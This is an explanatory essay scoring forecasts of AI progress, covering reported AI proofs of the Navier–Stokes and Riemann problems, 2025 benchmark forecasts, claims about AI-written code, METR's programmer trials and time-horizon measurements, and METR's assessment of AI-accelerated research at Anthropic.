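Averaging forecasts helps partly because the scores are squared errors, where lower is better. Anna gave an AI system a 10% chance of passing a medical test and Ben gave it 60%, so their average forecast is 35%. If the system passes, the average forecast scores 0.42, while Anna's 0.81 and Ben's 0.16 average 0.49. If it fails, the average forecast scores 0.12, while their individual scores average 0.19. Under this scoring, the mean forecast never does worse than the mean of the individual scores, and the gain is largest when people disagree. The tournament used medians, which usually behave similarly. But pooling cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and both groups'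 forecasts for the Olympiad were far too low.

### "A year or year and a half"

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and students solve them in an afternoon. The Millennium Prize Problems are far harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved.

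In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within "a year or year and a half", or between January and July 2026. Press coverage later identified it as the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", or form a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. Friction inside the fluid makes the equations hard to handle, so researchers often start with the Euler equations, which leave friction out. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who works with DeepMind, calls this approach "the natural path" in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*.

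Hassabis had some basis for his confidence. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published new unstable singularities in fluid equations related to Navier–Stokes. An unstable singularity forms only under extremely precise conditions, much as a pencil stays on its point only if nothing disturbs it, so ordinary simulations easily miss it. Mathematicians believe that the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations have no stable singularities when the fluid has no boundary, so anyone hoping to find a singularity in that case needed a way to find unstable ones. But DeepMind had not yet found one in the Navier–Stokes equations themselves.

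### What the expert panel expected

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answers of the 277 experts who replied were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

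The panel is not fully independent of developers, because Murphy and colleagues recruited some technical staff from leading AI companies, and 57 of the 277 respondents worked in industry. But the different kinds of expert gave similar answers, so this probably had little effect on the medians.

The medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% and the bottom tenth gave 10%.

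Experts with high forecasts often cited Hassabis. Those with low forecasts ignored him or distrusted company announcements. One of them preferred the president of the Clay institute, who knew the mathematics and had no product to sell. He had said in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium Prize Problems.

They also disagreed about what the Olympiad result meant. The optimists saw it as part of a rapid improvement in AI. A sceptical mathematician answered that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Many sceptics thought that AI could recombine existing ideas but not invent the new concepts these problems needed, and some said that inventing them would take an entirely different kind of AI system. The optimists replied that developers could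 pair existing language models with proof-checking software and human collaborators.

The sceptics also pointed out that people had solved one problem in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Counting from September 2025, that gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures are almost exactly the experts' medians, so the median expert's near-term forecast was about what one would expect if AI made no difference to the pace. However, the calculation covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

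Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, objected to this base rate for a different reason. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says the problems had existed for an average of about 100 years, not 25, which suggests even slower progress. Yet he gave 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, well above the median. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, so he had to judge whether it was hype. He also reminded himself that problems people find extremely hard are not always hard for computers.

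However, Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the prize rules. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute said so, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem varied widely on prediction platforms. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of an AI solution by the end of 2029 at 31%, while a nearly identical Manifold market put it at 55%. The gap suggests that few people were paying attention to either market. On Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* In November 2025, forecasters there put the chance at 38%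 and, on a related question, expected the next solution in September 2031.

### Navier–Stokes in September, Riemann in November

DeepMind had not produced a solution by the end of July 2026. On 26 August, Brown University (2026) reported that Gómez-Serrano's work was ongoing and that he had found singularities only in related equations.

OpenAI announced a solution 13 days later. It had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of the problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The effort grew from about 100 copies of the model to as many as 10,000. The copies worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

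The AI proved that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a singularity in finite time, even though the fluid's energy stays finite. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a written account of the proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI had yet produced, provided it withstood further scrutiny.

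It is unclear how much of this AI did alone. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute expertise in the subject. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about theirs. OpenAI said its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was made public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

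On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that this function equals zero only where s has real part ½, apart from some easily found exceptions. The hypothesis implies that a standard formula closely estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

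Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. The proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs.

The collaboration took about six weeks. Alpöge says he supplied the initial strategy, which combined two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his letter, in which he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, so Anthropic's success was also partly due to a rival's AI.

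Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. In August, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. Days before the proof, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035.

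### How wrong were the independent forecasters?

The Metaculus figure overstates the error because, as Mowshowitz points out, many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Suppose six of ten users answered 2045 two years ago and have not updated since, while the other four have just moved to 2028. The median is still 2045. On the Riemann question, the central estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and then fell quickly, which suggests that active users had moved further than the aggregate forecast. Mowshowitz thinks their real estimate was somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026".

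A median date also doesn't show how much probability forecasters give to other dates. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, but its 17 forecasters collectively gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. The question also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so somebody who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2027 could reasonably have answered with a date years later.

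Up-to-date forecasts were also too low. Williams reports that LEAP superforecasters had recently given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If the Lean proof counts as a solution, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Outdated answers therefore can't explain why this forecast, or Tao's, was too low.

The prize rules make the 2025 LEAP forecasts harder to score. The table shows the median expert's and Mayland's Brier scores under either outcome.

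| Forecast | Probability | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no" under the Clay rules, because nobody published a solution in 2025. The median expert will then score an excellent 0.01. A forecaster who foresaw both proofs and answered 100% would score 1.00, the worst possible.

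The 2030 question is open. A journal would need to publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028, and mathematicians would need to accept it within the following two years. In the only previous case, the institute made its decision seven years after publication. Navier–Stokes has the better chance because the explanation of the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long, though Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively.

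In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the evaluation as deliberately unhurried. On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) accepted that the Riemann proof had "been found and formally verified", but said that its rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Lean establishes correctness but does not help anybody understand 17 million lines of code.

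The words "substantially assist" could also lead to disputes. LEAP's criteria call for five specialists who would agree that the AI's part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than 900 pages long. He says it has problems and is far from ready. If he repairs it, some judges might say that an AI-assisted proof could have been produced without the AI.

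Because the question was partly about the prize, it would be unfair to grade the experts only on the mathematics, but the prize's rules shouldn't excuse their forecasts. Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027. The median expert gave five times as much, so many respondents were probably thinking about when AI would find a proof rather than when the institute would accept one. If so, their forecast was some 12 years too late, since a straight line between their 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 reaches 50% in about 2038. A better question would have asked whether independent mathematicians would confirm a proof in Lean by the end of 2027.

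### How right was Hassabis?

If Hassabis was forecasting what DeepMind would do, he was wrong. His 18 months ended in July 2026 with no solution, and OpenAI then solved the problem before DeepMind did. Traders on Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* gave his team a 22% chance in December 2025 and had lowered it to 13% by March 2026. If the team has no solution by the end of 2026, the March forecast will score 0.02.

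If he was forecasting when AI would solve a Millennium problem, he was about two months too early. He apparently also had the right problem. That would make his forecast far closer than those of the president of the Clay institute, the median expert on LEAP, and Tao.

He gave no probability, so his Brier score depends on how confident we take him to have been. If "close to solving" meant 80%, he scores 0.64 on the forecast that someone would produce a solution by July 2026. Moving the deadline to December would improve that to 0.04, but a scorer who moves deadlines after the event can make almost any developer look good. The Brier score also doesn't measure how narrowly he missed, which is the most informative part of his record here.

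It is less clear that Hassabis was right for the right reasons. DeepMind's published work searched for singularities in particular equations, whereas OpenAI gave a general model six unrelated problems at once. His inside knowledge was therefore about a method that did not produce the solution. He may have had a sound general sense of how fast AI was improving, or he may have been lucky. Human mathematicians were also making progress, and the Clay institute recalls "an increasing sense of anticipation" about Navier–Stokes after recent breakthroughs in the field.

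Insiders were not consistently better informed, either. On the day OpenAI's staff started the run that found a solution, they did not expect one. Later in September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was near a second success, but the next solution came two months later from an Anthropic mathematician and Anthropic's model. When several companies are trying, it is much safer to forecast that AI will solve a problem than that a particular company will.

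After the Riemann announcement, traders may have overcorrected. Within about a week, the market price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought the old price had been too low.

### Why checkable answers made mathematics move fast

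A proof checker like Lean is a fairly simple program. The author states a theorem and writes out each step of the proof, and the program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by rules the author cannot change. A proof with even one false step fails. Length is little obstacle to this kind of checking, so independent mathematicians could confirm, within a day of the announcement, 17 million lines that no human referee could have read.

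A proof checker makes mass searching worthwhile. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of producing a correct proof, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and 10,000 attempts, that chance is over 99.99%. Without a checker, the researchers would have about ten correct proofs hidden among about 9,990 wrong ones, many of them plausible. In practice, attempts by copies of one model are far from independent, and p may be zero for a problem that needs an idea the model can't produce. OpenAI's agents also shared their work instead of making separate attempts, but a checker still helps because each agent can rely on results another has verified.

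Checking also helps with training. One LEAP respondent doubted that AI could surpass experts at mathematics because developers would need problems whose correct solutions can be rewarded, which is difficult beyond the level of human experts. For formal proofs, a checker can mark millions of attempts at theorems no human has proved, without a mathematician. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

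Mathematics also avoids the delays that hold up other fields. A proof requires no patients, permits or insurers, so it can demonstrate an AI's capability as soon as somebody posts it. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours finding the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 producing the Lean verification. By contrast, Microsoft waited almost 16 months for a journal to publish its study of simulated patients.

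But mathematics was just as checkable in 2022, when the XPT forecasters gave Olympiad gold almost no chance. The later progress came from better models. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains that AI systems became good enough at writing computer code to write proofs in Lean. In January 2026, AI from OpenAI and the startup Harmonic solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using an argument close to earlier human work. Tao compared the AI to a clever student who had memorised everything without deep understanding. The Navier–Stokes proof came eight months later.

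Benchmark scores rise gradually, but the number of Millennium problems solved by AI stayed at zero until the first solution, so forecasters would have struggled to find a trend in it. Easier open problems were better evidence, because AI began to solve them more often and with less help as 2026 went on. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on open problems on 6 October, but most forecasters still did not expect the Riemann announcement six weeks later.

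Mathematical research involves more than proof. People posed the Navier–Stokes and Riemann questions, and Alpöge chose the initial line of attack on the Riemann question. At proving these particular theorems, AI working with a few people has done better than every mathematician who tried without it, which is superhuman performance on a narrow definition. Nobody has run a comparable test of how well AI chooses questions worth asking, or explains a proof so that others can use it. Williams suggests that the ability to prove hard theorems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding.

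## Software and AI research: benchmarks and company claims

In software, as in mathematics, a computer can check the work, in this case by running a program against a set of tests and counting the failures. AI developers also use AI to write their own code and run experiments, and they hope this will speed up the research behind the next AI system. Forecasts about research are much harder to check than forecasts about benchmark scores, because the scores are public and only insiders can see how fast a company's research is going.

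### Five benchmarks in 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. The website AI Digest ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automating AI research leads to very rapid progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI helped analyse the results a year later.

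The respondents were not typical experts. Most came through the social network X and AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

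| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

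All five forecasts were much closer to the actual results than a forecast of no change. On RE-Bench, the code that each entrant starts with scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1.

Two of the results come close to a comparison with human experts. Skilled machine-learning engineers who had eight hours for each RE-Bench task scored a median of 0.66, and the top tenth scored at least 1.22. The best AI score, 1.13, falls between the two, though it covers only five of the seven tasks. On OSWorld, computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, almost exactly the AI's score. But OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of the tasks in July 2025, so the students and the AI took somewhat different tests.

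The nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between one group's median that was too low and another's that was too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

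The forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Some respondents only remarked that the tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also expected developers not to publish high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help attackers. The organisers contributed to the error by giving the best existing score as 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

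### Revenue, risk and public concern

The median survey respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated revenue figure explains part of the gap. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Extrapolating the previous year's growth would have done little better. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, and another year at that rate would have produced about $20 billion.

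Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score of 0.25 from answering 50% every time. OpenAI controlled the scale, which was another weakness of these questions. When it replaced its scorecard in April 2025, it dropped the persuasion category, so nobody could resolve the survey's question on persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues thought at the time that the weapons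 question would also be void, but the organisers later resolved it as "yes".

About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is excellent calibration. The share was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to the forecasters' insight. Unlike revenue, a percentage score cannot exceed 100. Developers also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which helps scores keep rising, whereas revenue depends on what millions of customers decide to buy. Still, one year and a handful of questions are weak evidence for a general rule.

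Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is also weak evidence that someone is right about bigger questions. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

### "90 percent of the code"

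On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months (June to September 2025) the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months (March 2026) AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do, at least at first, so he was not forecasting that they would lose their jobs by those dates.

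He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. A company could count the lines an AI suggests, the lines programmers accept, or the lines that end up in the finished product. The first count can be far larger than the last.

In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. If so, he was about right for his own company and at most a month late, but he had not published data that would let anyone check. Later figures make the claim plausible. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was reporting about eight times as much code output as before. If its staff still wrote as much by hand as they used to, they would be writing one-eighth of the code and AI the other 87.5%. AI can therefore write nearly 90% of a company's code without people writing any less.

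Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code failed for software in general. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47% of developers used AI tools daily. The other 53% would have had to write almost no code by hand for AI to have written 90% of all code that year. In 2026, at least six months after Amodei's deadline, Alphabet said AI generated 50% of new code at Google, which builds its own models. In February 2026 METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. AI's total share was higher, since that figure covers only one tool.

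Amodei spoke of the world's code, so his prediction is most naturally read as a general one. He assumed that everyone else would soon work the way his own staff did, which is a common mistake for someone with inside knowledge.

Even a correct forecast about code would be a poor guide to research. In a METR note (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates how much eight times as much code would increase the research output of Anthropic's researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, the standard economic formula for this shows output rising by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

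Both figures assume that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of human-written code. AI-written code may be more verbose, and much of the extra code may test ideas that fail. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR first tried to measure such gains directly between February and June 2025, and almost nobody had predicted the result. It paid 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

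| Source of estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| Participants, forecast | 24% less |
| Participants, looking back | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the machine-learning experts expected 62 minutes with it, and METR measured 119. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but it excludes every forecast in the table. The participants' error is the most worrying because they had just done the work. The result applies to one kind of programmer, using early 2025 tools on familiar code where AI could help least, so it does not show that AI slowed programmers in general.

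METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR warns that both estimates probably understate the benefit.

Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part in METR's study. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks in case METR made them do the work without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

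For example, a programmer might have eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up these programmers by early 2026, but it could not tell from its data by how much. The speedup had become harder to measure because people had come to rely on the tools.

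Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, participants in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but its participants' mistake is a reason to discount the survey answers. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed.

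### Time horizons

Time horizons measure what AI can do by itself, so they don't rely on people's opinions of how helpful it is. LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected a horizon of about three and a half hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours, a full working day, at the same success rate in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037.

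METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its latest paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour.

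Nobody should compare the 27 hours with the forecasts directly, because a system completes shorter tasks more reliably. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple version,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The rate is 80% when t = H × 4^(−1/k). With k = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about 6.8 hours. With a gentler curve, k = 0.7, it is about 3.7 hours.

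On this rough conversion, the best public models had already passed the LEAP medians for the end of 2026, though perhaps only narrowly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach eight hours between December 2026 and March 2027. The superforecasters' median forecast would then be too late by about a year or more, the experts' by about three years, and the public's by a decade.

An important weakness of the conversion is that METR changed its set of tasks in November. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested how uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long people take would affect the results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. A LEAP question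 about the doubling time would therefore have had a more trustworthy answer than one about hours.

LEAP's experts had underestimated AI progress in coding before. In late 2025 they predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, compared with the roughly two implied by the 2026 forecast. That difference of three problems is a much smaller error than reaching the 2030 forecast five years early suggests.

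### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can set a goal it expects to miss, so these are not quite forecasts. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system to which people can assign clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten would meet it. It also includes no list of tasks and no outside judge.

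METR's measurements give the claim some independent support. A horizon of 27 hours means that public models can complete about half of well-specified tasks of that length, which is nearly three and a half working days. "Intern" is a reasonable description of that ability, although the models are rather unreliable.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI published in November about its own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI. For Google, the ratio is 41. At OpenAI's ratio, a benchmark horizon of eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of real work.

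Naam's comparison may exaggerate the gap. The benchmark figure is estimated from general capability scores, not measured directly by METR, and OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving AI increasingly complex tasks. If people always give a system the hardest work it might manage, its success rate will stay low even while it improves. But the gap is a factor of 33, so it could shrink considerably and still be large. Real research tasks have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, and researchers lose time when a system fails on them.

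The goal for 2028 depends more on judgment. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. In November METR tested something similar by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is hard to train for because the choice, unlike a proof, may take months to turn out right or wrong.

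OpenAI has so far described the automated researcher only as a system that can advance AI research under human supervision. Unless the company adds resolution criteria before March 2028, it will again be the only one to judge whether it succeeded.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders can check a developer's claims if the developer gives them access to internal information. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staff and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

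METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
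| Capabilities index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Capabilities index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Capabilities index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The range is wide enough to include almost no acceleration, partly because Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes any later rise look larger.

METR had access to newer internal models, and including them raised its estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains. They also made it less plausible that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. A sceptic could still have argued this from the public models alone. METR could also see how fast the company's computing power was growing, and it confidently ruled out that growth as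 the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that telling the public the figure was about 2 would have been more informative than saying it was below 2.

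The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

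METR had found simpler mistakes in an earlier report, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's models automating research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Readers cannot check most of the November assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state that it had found something and that Anthropic had redacted it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for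 data. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's announcement, because METR chose the methods and wrote the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure for their own work, estimating in informal emoji polls that the company's best internal model sped it up about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its trial of programmers is a good reason to do so.

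The two figures do not necessarily conflict. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at the same pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total pace, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of that speed-up, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it.

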